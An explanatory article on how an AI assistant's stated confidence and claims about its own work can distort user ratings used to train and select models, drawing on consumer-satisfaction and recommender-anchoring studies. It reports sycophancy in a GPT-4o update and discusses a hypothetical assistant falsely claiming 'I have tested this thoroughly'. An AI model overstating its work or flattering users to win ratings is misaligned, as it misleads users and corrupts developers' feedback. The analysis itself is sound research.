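# How an AI's self-presentation and stated confidence distort user satisfaction ratings

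## What does a user's rating of an AI measure, and how can the AI change it?

A user rating of an AI is any judgement a person makes of its output, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, a score out of five, a reply to a survey question, or a choice between two answers. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these ratings to learn which version of a model people prefer, and they use some of them to train the next version. Unlike most things people rate, an assistant comments on its own work. Its message may include a remark about how sure it is, how carefully it checked, or what kind of expert it is, and the user gives one rating to the whole message. If the remark raises or lowers that rating, the developer is likely to attribute the change to the quality of the help.

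### How developers collect ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the form of rating most users know. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models (the text-generating systems inside chatbots), lists them among the most common ways to gather feedback once a model is in public use. Users rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that over nine weeks, 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, rated roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 conversations with a large Chinese assistant, against more than 10,000 cases in which a user repeated the request. Most dissatisfied users seem never to press the button, and Hong and colleagues describe pressing it as an immediate reaction with little deliberation. A rating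 can still affect what a company may train on. Anthropic does not train on conversations from its business products by default, but according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumb in either direction stores the whole conversation and allows the company to train on it.

A pairwise choice shows a person two answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. Sometimes it also records how strongly they prefer it, which developers later reduce to a win or loss. Paid labellers make these choices under detailed written instructions. Visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing models, also make them, as do ordinary users when an app shows them two drafts and asks which is better. The choice shows only that the person preferred one answer to the other, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. In everyday use, a person normally sees a single answer and has nothing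 to compare it with, so the assistant's own description of the answer may be the closest thing they have to a standard for judging it.

Surveys are more common in research. After a conversation or each answer, the researcher asks people how satisfied they were or how much they trust the system, usually on a numbered scale.

In an A/B test, the developer splits users at random between two versions of a model and compares totals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how often people come back. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes tests that typically gave each version a tenth of the traffic and measured results for a week. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show why one version won. The same rise in these totals could come from a version that helps users more or from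 one that promotes itself more effectively.

### From ratings to training

Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a second model to approximate one from ratings. This reward model takes in a request and an answer and outputs a number. In the usual method, which Lambert describes, people choose between two answers, and training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The developer then has the assistant write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can also use reactions to single answers instead of pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to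 predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. An assistant trained partly on those predictions received 28% more hearts in an A/B test. The same reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, because it was trained only on hearts and its scores reflected whatever led people to give them.

RLHF is one of several training stages. In the RLHF Book, the full online text of the same work, Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. Ratings matter most for qualities a program can't check, especially style and tone.

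User ratings also influence which models reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in the A/B test liked it. Within days it began to withdraw the update for sycophancy, or telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes, including the new reward signal, that may have combined to cause the failure.

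### What a rating picks up

Ratings track quality loosely, and most loosely among answers that are already good. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates users' preferences from their choices between pairs of answers. When two answers differ only in their accuracy scores and a user with average tastes is willing to accept either, the user picks a 7 out of 10 over a 3 about 73% of the time, but a 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 60% of the time. A plausible reason is that users can see length at a glance but need knowledge or effort to notice the last few points of accuracy.

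Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar pattern in 29,347 answers that 1,396 people scored from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Before the conversations, the participants said how much they cared about factuality, helpfulness and other qualities. Features outside that list, such as length, formatting and refusal language, correlated with the scores at least as strongly as the text measures that Chen and colleagues designed to represent the listed qualities. Those measures were crude, and a correlation cannot show that length itself raised the scores. But the gap between what people say they reward and what correlates with a high score means that other influences could have a considerable effect on ratings.

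Users can be less satisfied with a more reliable assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran one model under four sets of instructions and randomly assigned 398 people to the resulting assistants, some to discuss policy questions and some to get feedback on emails. The assistant told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, compared with 59.6% for the same model without special instructions. Participants found the more accurate assistant less satisfying and less respectful. The accuracy and satisfaction scores come from different tasks, so the experiment shows that people disliked the more reliable assistant's manner, not that they marked down correct answers. A good decision can also lead more directly to a low rating. *WildReward* (2026) notes that users often react badly when a model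 correctly refuses a sensitive request.

### A repaired spreadsheet

An example helps separate the help an AI gives from what it says about that help. A freelance photographer keeps a year of business expenses in a spreadsheet for a tax return. The total looks too low, so the photographer uploads the file and asks an assistant to find and fix the error. The assistant finds that the formula adds up rows 2 to 40, although the entries run to row 52. It extends the range, runs no further checks, and returns the file with a short report. It has missed that the photographer typed the amount in row 47 as text, which the formula skips. The new total looks reasonable but is still slightly too low.

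When an AI assistant repairs a file and reports on its work, the repaired file is the help the user receives. The assistant could report on the same file in different ways, and everything in the report that conveys the assistant's competence, effort, character or results is self-presentation.

Stated confidence includes anything that conveys how sure the assistant is, such as a percentage, a brisk tone, or the sentence "This is definitely the cause." "I have tested this thoroughly" is a claim about finished work. A promise at the outset to return a file without errors would belong in the same category, since both are assurances of quality that the user has not yet been able to judge. "I am an expert tax assistant" is a self-description, which is about the assistant and makes no claim about the file.

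These statements differ in what could prove them wrong. Row 47 shows that the short range was not the whole cause. A log of the assistant's actions would show that it ran no tests. Hardly anything in a single session could settle whether the assistant is an expert.

### How the words reach the rating

What an assistant says before it helps sets the user's expectations. If it promises a photographer a file without errors, the photographer will expect one. That expectation may lead the photographer to judge the file as closer to what was promised (assimilation), or it may make any shortfall feel worse (contrast). A designer can raise the same expectation with a label on the app or an advertisement. But users may trust a company's description and a chatbot's boast to different degrees, so evidence about such descriptions may not apply to what a model says about itself.

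Other statements serve as evidence that the work is correct. The photographer asked for help because the fault was hard to find, and may have no quick way to confirm that it is gone, so "I have tested this thoroughly" takes the place of a check. Correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) observes, so a user's suspicion may depend on visible signs of a possible error, such as a stated doubt. People do seem to use a system's certainty in this way. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. The participants reported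 confidence in a decision, not satisfaction with the AI, so this is evidence that the AI's certainty affects users' confidence, but not that it affects their ratings. A photographer who discovers the problem in row 47 months later may also think less of the assistant, but only after the thumbs-up has been recorded.

An AI's words can also affect a rating without changing what the user believes about the work. Han and colleagues report that in Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users also tend to give thumbs ratings at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. Reward models trained on such reactions relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the reply they were supposed to score. Psychologists have long known that an overall impression affects ratings of particular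 qualities, a finding that Chen and colleagues trace back to 1920. A cheerful "All done, your return is in great shape!" could therefore raise a rating because it comes just when users tend to give one. The evidence from farewells is indirect, though, because a goodbye is warm without claiming any competence, and satisfied users may be more likely to stay long enough to receive one.

### Contamination, and why accurate confidence is not a fault

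Suppose that a researcher gives the same repaired file to two large groups of people in the photographer's position. One group receives it with a bare note, "Extended the total to row 52." The other receives the same note and the sentence "I have tested this thoroughly." The first group's ratings average 4.0 out of 5 and the second group's 4.4. The file was identical, so the sentence produced the extra 0.4. Write R(a, s) for the average rating of answer a when it comes with self-presentation s. Then the effect of the words is

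R(a, s₁) − R(a, s₀)

where s₀ is the bare note and s₁ the note with the claim. Because the assistant ran no tests, the claim gave users nothing of value, and the whole difference is contamination: the part of a rating that comes from what the system says about itself or its answer and not from the quality of the help. The number can be negative, if the claim irritates people or sets them up for a disappointment. It is also always relative to the version chosen for comparison. Even the bare note makes an impression, and no reply is free of self-presentation altogether.

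Removing the effect of every remark an AI makes about its answer from a user's rating would be misleading, because some of those remarks are part of the help. Two assistants might each repair the same 100 spreadsheets and get the same 80 right. One writes "definitely fixed" on all of them. The other says that it is 95% sure about 60 files, of which 57 are right, and only a little better than even about the remaining 40, of which 23 are right. The repairs are identical, but the second assistant's users can spend their checking time on the 40 doubtful files, which contain 17 of the 20 failures, while the first assistant's users don't know where to look. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, and well-calibrated doubt can protect people. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which first-person hedges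 such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

The second assistant deserves a higher rating if its warnings saved users from errors. But if users rate the first one higher because "definitely fixed" is pleasant to read, the wording has distorted the rating, which is easiest to see on the 20 files where the statement was false. The same distinction applies to the photographer's assistant. If it had really tested every formula, it would probably have found the error in row 47, and saying so would have been useful to someone about to file a tax return.

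## Do high expectations raise or lower satisfaction?

Consumer researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether a seller should praise a product before the customer tries it. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019) reviews 325 studies on the subject. Praise might make the customer judge the product more favourably, but modesty might leave room for a pleasant surprise. Each possibility has a theory behind it, and the theories disagree about how ratings of an unchanged product move as expectations rise, which researchers can measure.

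### Four predicted curves

Suppose that people with no particular expectations rate a product 6 out of 10 on average, and that we then change only what people expect of it.

Assimilation theory predicts that ratings move towards expectations. If a product would otherwise get a 6, someone who expected a 7 rates it a little above 6 and someone who expected a 5 rates it a little below, so ratings rise with expectations. Researchers first explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of learning that something you chose is worse than you thought, which people can relieve by deciding that it isn't so bad. Schiebler points out that dissonance only explains disappointments. A product that turns out better than expected confirms that people chose well, so they have no reason to mark it down. A later explanation, which covers both directions, is that people treat an expectation as a hypothesis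 and favour evidence that fits it while they use the product.

Contrast theory predicts that higher expectations lower satisfaction, because people's surprise at the gap between expectation and experience makes the gap look larger than it is. An experience that merits a 6 would feel like a 5 to someone with high expectations and a 7 to someone with low ones.

According to the theory of generalised negativity, any mismatch between expectation and performance is unpleasant, even a favourable one, and this makes people like the product less. Under this theory, satisfaction is highest when the expectation is exactly right and falls when it is too high or too low.

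Assimilation-contrast theory predicts that people play down small gaps between what they expected and what they got, and exaggerate large ones. Ratings would then be high when expectations are very low, because the product pleasantly surprises people. They would fall below 6 when people expect slightly too little, rise through 6 to a peak when people expect slightly too much, and fall again when expectations are far too high.

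The table applies each theory to the product that deserves a 6. Every rating shifts by a quarter of the gap, which is an arbitrary figure. In the last column, a one-point gap counts as small and a four-point gap as large.

| Expected score | Assimilation | Contrast | Generalised negativity | Assimilation-contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
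| 7 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An experimenter who compares only expectations of 5 and 7 would see the same rise in satisfaction under assimilation and assimilation-contrast. With expectations of 2 and 10, assimilation-contrast would look like plain contrast, and generalised negativity would look like no effect. Many experiments used just two levels of expectation, so some of their results may disagree because they compared different levels.

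### Satisfaction as expectation plus disconfirmation

In 1980 Richard Oliver proposed a different model, which came to dominate the field. In this model, a person's expectation sets a baseline, much as the temperature a hand is used to sets the baseline for whether water feels warm. After using the product, the person registers how far it exceeded or fell short of that baseline, which is called disconfirmation. Satisfaction is the expected level plus or minus the disconfirmation.

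The trouble starts when disconfirmation is simply performance minus expectation. Write S for satisfaction, E for expectation and P for performance. Then S = E + (P − E) = P, and expectations drop out of the model, as Schiebler observes. Giving the two parts different weights brings expectations back but leaves their effect open:

S = bE + d(P − E) = dP + (b − d)E

Higher expectations raise satisfaction if b is larger than d (assimilation), lower it if d is larger (contrast), and have no effect if the two are equal. The model doesn't specify the values of b and d, so it is compatible with all three results.

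Oliver avoided the cancellation by treating disconfirmation as a feeling separate from the expectation. Researchers measure it by asking people afterwards whether the product was worse or better than expected. Schiebler objects that Oliver also advised sellers not to raise expectations too high, for fear of disappointment, and that this advice only makes sense if expectations affect disconfirmation. Another problem is that people must compare the product with their memory of what they expected, and using the product may already have changed that memory.

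Schiebler's meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, supports these doubts. Across 47 samples, people with higher expectations reported slightly more positive disconfirmation (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation should tend to be negative if people were subtracting what they expected from what they got. Disconfirmation and satisfaction correlated at 0.60 on average, and in 11 of 113 studies at 0.80 or more, which is about what one would expect from asking the same question twice. "Was it better than you expected?" may be little more than another way to ask "Did you like it?", so a developer who asks users the first question may not learn what they expected.

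### Experiments that changed the expectation

The cleaner evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher sets the expectation and the product stays the same. Cardozo ran the first well-known one, using pens, in 1965. Among participants who had made little effort to get the pen, those with high expectations rated it lower than those with low expectations, as contrast theory predicts, but the pattern reversed among those who had made a lot of effort. Schiebler found very little other evidence for a direct contrast effect.

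Some apparent contrast may also come from the rating scale. Dimofte and Johansson (2009) draw on research showing that people adjust the meaning of word-anchored scales, such as "slow" to "fast", to fit what they are judging. People rate things more generously when they expect little of them, so a difference that appears when they answer in seconds or dollars can shrink, vanish or reverse on a worded scale. A person might call a free chatbot's answer "excellent" and the same answer from a paid accountant "adequate" while thinking equally well of the content. Low expectations would then seem to raise satisfaction although the experience had not changed.

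Olshavsky and Miller (1972) varied both expectation and performance, using a tape recorder that worked well for some participants and poorly for others. In both cases, participants who expected more rated it higher. This is assimilation, which assimilation-contrast theory also predicts if the gaps between expectation and performance were small enough.

Separating those two theories requires testing more than two levels of expectation. Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, gave different groups descriptions of a ballpoint pen that ranged from understatement to strong exaggeration. Ratings rose as the descriptions became more favorable, then fell when the gap between the description and the pen became too great. The most exaggerated description led to lower ratings than a somewhat less exaggerated one. That comparison doesn't show whether strong exaggeration did worse than an accurate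 description, a distinction that people who cite the experiment as a warning against overselling can easily miss.

Olson and Dover (1979) told one group that a coffee was not bitter, then served them a bitter brew. A second group drank the same coffee without hearing any claim about it. The first group was disappointed but still rated the coffee higher than the second group did, so the false claim raised ratings overall even though the taste contradicted it.

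Disappointment therefore doesn't necessarily lower a rating. If Olson and Dover had only asked the first group whether the coffee lived up to its description, they would have recorded a letdown and might have concluded that the claim had backfired. The group that heard nothing provides the baseline, as the bare note did for the repaired spreadsheet. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reading complaints that an assistant overpromised as proof that the promises lowered its ratings. But the result concerns one quality of one drink, and people can more easily convince themselves that a coffee is mild than that a broken formula works. An experiment that Olson and Dover published three years earlier was inconclusive.

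Claims about a product affect satisfaction less when the product is easier to judge. Churchill and Surprenant (1982) tested three levels of expectation against three levels of performance, once with a plant and once with a video disc player. For the plant, the roles of expectation, performance and disconfirmation roughly matched theory. For the player, satisfaction depended on performance alone. Expectations did influence disconfirmation, people's sense that the player was better or worse than expected, but disconfirmation had no effect on satisfaction. Tse and Wilton (1988), in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, followed this up with 62 people and a record player whose sound the researchers could distort. They too found that performance affected satisfaction directly, beyond any effect through expectations or disconfirmation.

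### How large is the effect?

The pooled results support assimilation, the view that high expectations raise satisfaction. Schiebler combined 82 samples with 19,102 people and found an average correlation of 0.29 between expectations and satisfaction. Satisfaction was much more closely related to how well people thought the product performed, with a correlation of 0.65.

The correlation of 0.29 is probably too high as an estimate of how much a claim can affect satisfaction. In surveys that ask about expectations and satisfaction at the same time, the correlation is 0.40, partly because pleased customers remember having expected good things. In surveys that record expectations beforehand, it is 0.27, but that figure still includes people who had good reason to expect good service and then received it. Experiments remove most of this ambiguity, and across 26 of them the correlation was 0.18,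 which means expectations account for about 3% of the differences in satisfaction between people.

Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck (2025), in *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction*, later enlarged the analysis to 168 studies. In the appendix, they estimate the direct effect of expectations at 0.11, after allowing for performance and disconfirmation, and list each study's results. Churchill and Surprenant found correlations of 0.09 and 0.18 between expectation and satisfaction in two experiments, with 126 and 180 people. Ross and Kraft (1983) found −0.16 and −0.22 in two experiments with 160 people each, while Wirtz and Mattila (2001) found 0.42 with 111 people. These differences suggest that the effect depends heavily on circumstances, so the average is a poor guide to any single case.

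The effect of expectations seems to depend partly on how hard the quality is to see. Schiebler found a correlation of 0.33 for services and 0.23 for products, and suggests that services are more ambiguous, so people rely more on what they expected. Oliver allowed for an extreme case of this. Someone who buys a hand sanitiser can't tell how well it works and has almost no performance to compare with the promise, so their satisfaction depends mostly on what they expected. Much of what people ask of an AI is closer to the sanitiser than to the record player. The photographer, for example, can see that the total has changed but not that row 47 is missing from it.

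The positive average doesn't rule out assimilation-contrast. A correlation measures only a straight-line trend, so if most researchers tested believable claims, it would reflect the rising middle of the curve and miss the drop at the end.

### Fitting the whole curve

Testing for that drop takes a better method than the one most researchers used for decades, which was to subtract each person's expectation from the performance they reported and relate the difference to satisfaction. That method treats a person who expected 2 and got 4 the same as one who expected 6 and got 8, although the second had a much better product. It can also show an effect of expectations where none exists. Even if satisfaction depends only on performance, the difference will still rise and fall with satisfaction because it is calculated from performance, and a researcher could easily attribute the result to expectations.

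Polynomial regression keeps the two scores apart and lets the data decide how they combine. In its common form it estimates

S = b₀ + b₁E + b₂P + b₃E² + b₄EP + b₅P²

The result is a surface with expectation and performance as the horizontal axes and satisfaction as the height. Subtracting expectation from performance is equivalent to fixing b₂ at −b₁ and all the later terms at zero. Without those restrictions, a surface that slopes only along the performance axis means that performance alone matters, and a ridge where expectation equals performance means generalised negativity. The squared terms allow one bend in each direction, but the assimilation-contrast curve turns twice, so capturing all of it also requires cubed terms.

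Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, used this method to compare six models. Four were the theories in the table, and the other two were that only experience matters and that only expectations matter. They surveyed 1,113 people twice about new software at work, asking how useful people expected it to be and then how useful they found it. Assimilation-contrast best explained satisfaction, how much people used the software, and whether they intended to use it.

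This is the strongest support for assimilation-contrast among people using a real tool at work. But the field study did not assign expectations at random, and employees with high hopes for new software may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect their ratings. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use*, adding that people weigh a shortfall more heavily than an equal surplus. Schiebler lists 1,113 participants for that study too. If they were the same people, the two papers should be counted as one piece of evidence.

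Other studies using the same method have produced conflicting results. Venkatesh and Goyal (2010) followed 1,143 personnel software users and found that a mismatch with expectations in either direction lowered their intention to keep using the software, a pattern called generalised negativity. In a 2008 study of 648 banking software users, and in Schiebler's own experiment, in which 269 people judged a drugstore product, only performance mattered. Software users resemble AI assistant users more closely than coffee drinkers do, but researchers have found three different curves even among software users.

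### From one product to a conversation

In most of these studies, people heard one claim about a single product and rated the product soon after using it. In a conversation with an AI, each reply also affects what the user expects of the next. A user who catches an error after a promise of perfect work will probably discount the next promise, while one who has had ten good answers may believe it completely. None of the four curves accounts for that history. An effect that holds for a first message could fade or build up by the twentieth, and we can't learn which from experiments with a single cup of coffee.

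The theories also apply to only some of what an assistant says. "I will return a file without errors" creates an expectation and belongs on the horizontal axis of the graph. "I have tested this thoroughly" comes with the finished file and changes how good the work appears, which Oliver would call perceived performance. In satisfaction research, perceived performance correlates with satisfaction much more strongly than expectations do. But in most of these studies, perceived performance reflects a product people had used, not a seller's remark about it, so the stronger correlation does not establish that claims about finished work move ratings more than promises do.

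A high promise is likely to raise early ratings, because contrast requires the user to have noticed a gap between the promise and the result. If the photographer rates the repaired file before finding the error in row 47, the promise can raise the rating with little to offset it. A company selling a product has to consider the customer's next purchase, so *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market* (Kopalle and Lehmann, 2006) models the choice of a promise over two periods, whereas a thumbs-up rating usually covers only the first.

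Surveys of AI assistant users can settle little about how expectations affect satisfaction. Brill, Munoz and Miller (2019) questioned 244 people about digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Expectations and satisfaction correlated at 0.83, among the highest figures in the appendix to the 2025 meta-analysis. But participants answered all the questions at the same time, and expectations also correlated at 0.83 with disconfirmation. The people who reported the highest expectations were the most likely to say that the assistant had surpassed them, although high expectations are the hardest to surpass. The most likely explanation is that users who liked their assistant answered every question favourably, including the one about what they had expected before they tried it.

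## Can a system's own predictions change the ratings it learns from?

Recommender systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon, are the closest well-studied precedent for an AI that influences its own feedback. Many of them show a user a predicted rating for an item, then collect the user's own rating and learn from it. Since 2003, researchers have tested whether seeing the prediction changes the user's rating. The effect of a prediction is easier to measure than that of a description of a pen or a coffee, because researchers can raise or lower the number by an exact amount and see how much users' ratings change.

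### The feedback loop

Suppose someone joins a film site and rates a few films. The system finds people who gave similar ratings and uses their other ratings to estimate how the newcomer would rate films they haven't seen, a method known as collaborative filtering. It shows the newcomer its estimate for one of these films, say 4.5 stars. The newcomer then watches the film and rates it. The site compares this rating with the estimate to measure the system's accuracy, and also adds it to the data used for later predictions, for this user and for people with similar tastes.

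The prediction is supposed to influence what the user chooses to watch, but not the rating they give afterwards, which developers treat as a plain report of how much the user liked the film. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for cases in which the prediction does influence the rating.

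### Films that people had already seen

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) ran early experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site built by their research group at the University of Minnesota. In one, users re-rated films they had rated before. They were highly consistent when the site showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, they tended to move towards it. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a news release about the study, the site could even lead users to turn a negative rating into a positive one, or the reverse. In another experiment, users rated films they had never rated on the site. Some saw accurate predictions and others saw skewed ones, and both groups tended to rate towards the predictions they saw.

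Users expressed dissatisfaction with the system when its predictions were inaccurate, and Cosley and colleagues concluded that users can detect a system that manipulates them. A skewed prediction could therefore move a film's rating towards it while lowering users' opinion of the site, and a developer who looked only at film ratings would miss their dissatisfaction. The same could happen with an AI assistant if a boast earned a thumbs-up for one answer but made the user less likely to return. Joseph Konstan, a co-author of the study, said that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. The experiments in the release don't establish the long-term effect, because none of them followed users over months.

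These results are harder to interpret because someone who saw a film a year ago may not be sure how much they liked it, and may take the prediction as a reminder.

### A sitcom with a made-up rating

To remove memory from the problem, Adomavicius and colleagues had people rate something they had just watched. They described three experiments in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, and in a 2013 journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

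In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a five-star scale that allowed half stars. Most of them also saw a rating, randomly set to 1.5 or 4.5, that the system had supposedly predicted for them. Some saw it before the episode and others afterwards, just before giving their own rating. The screen presented the number either plainly, as what "our recommender system thinks" the viewer would give, or as a tentative figure from a system "in its early stages of development". A control group of 29 people saw no number and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

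| When and how people saw the number | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, stated plainly | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, stated plainly | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from an early test version | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The pull towards the number is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a value they have just seen and don't adjust far enough from it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were biased towards the number on the wheel, although people knew it was random.

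Showing the number after the episode shifted ratings about as much as showing it before. This is hard to explain by expectations, because a number shown afterward can't have changed how anyone watched. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect probably occurs while people are deciding what rating to give. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing. But if the conclusion is right, an assistant's remark about finished work could change a rating without first raising expectations.

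When the number came from an early test version, the difference between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars, small enough to be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that people consider the system's reliability rather than simply echoing a number. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The drop from 0.70 to 0.25 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, calculated from the published averages and spreads, so it could also be due to chance. The wording also both described the system as in "early stages of development" and used "tentatively" to express uncertainty about this particular number, and the design can't separate the effects of the two.

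### How far ratings follow the number

The second experiment replaced the random numbers with a real algorithm's predictions of how each of 197 people would rate a show they had never seen. They then watched an episode and rated it. People who saw the prediction raised by 1.5 stars rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction on average, while those who saw it lowered by 1.5 stars rated it 0.12 stars below. Showing people the true prediction had almost no effect on the average rating, which was 0.13 stars above the prediction, compared with 0.14 for people who saw no prediction. The difference between the raised and lowered groups was clear, but each group's difference from the people who saw the true prediction was borderline.

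The third experiment tested smaller and larger changes to predicted ratings on the same people. After rating 50 jokes, 61 participants read 40 more, each with a predicted rating beside it. The researchers had altered 30 of these predictions.

| Change to the displayed prediction | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating minus true prediction | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

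For each star added to or subtracted from the prediction, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on average. The correlation between the alteration and the rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals, so some people followed the prediction closely and others didn't follow it at all.

The averages form a roughly straight line, with no sign of the reversal that assimilation-contrast theory predicts when a claim is far too high. But the experiment was not a strong test of that theory, because the researchers made their largest changes only to jokes with middling predictions, to keep the altered number on the scale, and few participants can have seen an absurd claim.

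It is also unclear whether exaggeration moves ratings more than understatement. In the sitcom experiment, the low number moved ratings further from the control group's than the high number did. In the second experiment, about half the participants happened to watch the same comedy, and among them the raised prediction had a larger effect than the lowered one. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular shows.

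The effect also appears when people spend money. This matters because participants in a laboratory have little reason to rate carefully, which might make them easier to sway. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues describe in their 2022 review, participants named their own price for digital songs, up to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating by one star increased what they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The predictions were in stars and the prices in cents, so participants can't merely have been repeating the number on the screen.

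### Three harms

Cosley and colleagues pointed out three problems that follow when predictions influence ratings, and the later papers take them up.

When a system's predictions influence users' ratings, the system learns from worse data. Two people might both give a film four stars, one after seeing a prediction of 4.5 and the other after seeing a prediction of 2. The second person probably liked the film more, but the system treats their tastes as matching and uses each person's ratings to predict the other's.

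Developers may also think the system is more accurate than it is. Let T be the rating a person would have given without seeing a prediction, P the prediction they see, and w the fraction of the distance they move towards it. Their actual rating is then

R = T + w(P − T)

and the error that the developer measures is

P − R = (1 − w)(P − T)

If w is 0.35, a prediction that is two stars too high will look only 1.3 stars too high. In the joke experiment, the researchers raised predictions by 1.5 stars, but the displayed numbers exceeded people's ratings by only about 1 star, so roughly a third of the deliberate error did not show up in the comparison.

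This inflation of accuracy seems to be smaller for unaltered predictions. The formula implies that ratings should cluster about a third more tightly around a prediction when people can see it. In the joke experiment, the standard deviation of the gap between rating and prediction fell only from 1.07 stars to 0.97, and in the second television experiment it didn't fall. One possible reason is that much of the scatter comes from people using the scale inconsistently, which seeing a prediction would not change.

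People can also exploit this effect. A shop could inflate the predicted ratings of stock it wants to clear, which would lead real customers to rate those items higher, though by less than the inflation. Outsiders can try the same thing by flooding a site with fake reviews. The MovieLens results suggest that misled customers who return to leave honest ratings correct such attacks more slowly than site owners had hoped, because the false rating shifts the customers' own ratings towards it.

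A small influence on ratings can also grow. The Living Library's *Social influence bias* summarises a large experiment on a social news site in which a fake positive rating made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct fake negative ratings. However, they were responding to what looked like other people's opinions, not to a system's prediction. As of the 2022 review, researchers had done little to establish how long the influence of a system's prediction lasts or how it changes with repeated use.

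### From films to answers

An assistant that writes "This fixes the error" shows the user its own verdict before the user gives a rating, which the developer may then use for training. A film site does the same when it displays predicted ratings. The recommender research also suggests that the explicit verdict matters more than the act of recommending. Lists of a user's top recommendations produced no detectable bias when shown without ratings, but produced the usual bias when the ratings were included. By analogy, a repaired file would influence the user's rating less on its own than with an assurance that it is now correct.

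The experiments used ratings, but assistants mostly describe their work in words. Adomavicius and colleagues list the effect of text as an open question in the review. The bias was stronger when the prediction and the user's response had the same format, which suggests that a sentence might affect a thumbs-up less than one star rating affects another, though it might still have some effect. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying predictions, and none removed the bias completely.

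A recommender also comments on other people's films, whereas an assistant comments on its own work, so users have more reason to discount what the assistant says. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose or altered the prediction that participants saw. The closest match to a model describing its own work is the case where participants saw the algorithm's real prediction, and in the television experiment those participants' average rating did not change. Whether predictions distort the average rating therefore seems to depend on whether they are too high or too low, and a language model's claims about its work may well be too high.

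The largest difference is that a film rating has no right answer. Someone who gives a sitcom 3.5 stars after seeing a predicted rating of 4.5 hasn't made a mistake, so researchers can detect the prediction's influence only by comparing groups. But a developer can check whether a spreadsheet formula includes row 52, and can count how often users gave high ratings to faulty repairs. Users who check the file themselves have good reason to believe it over the assistant's description.

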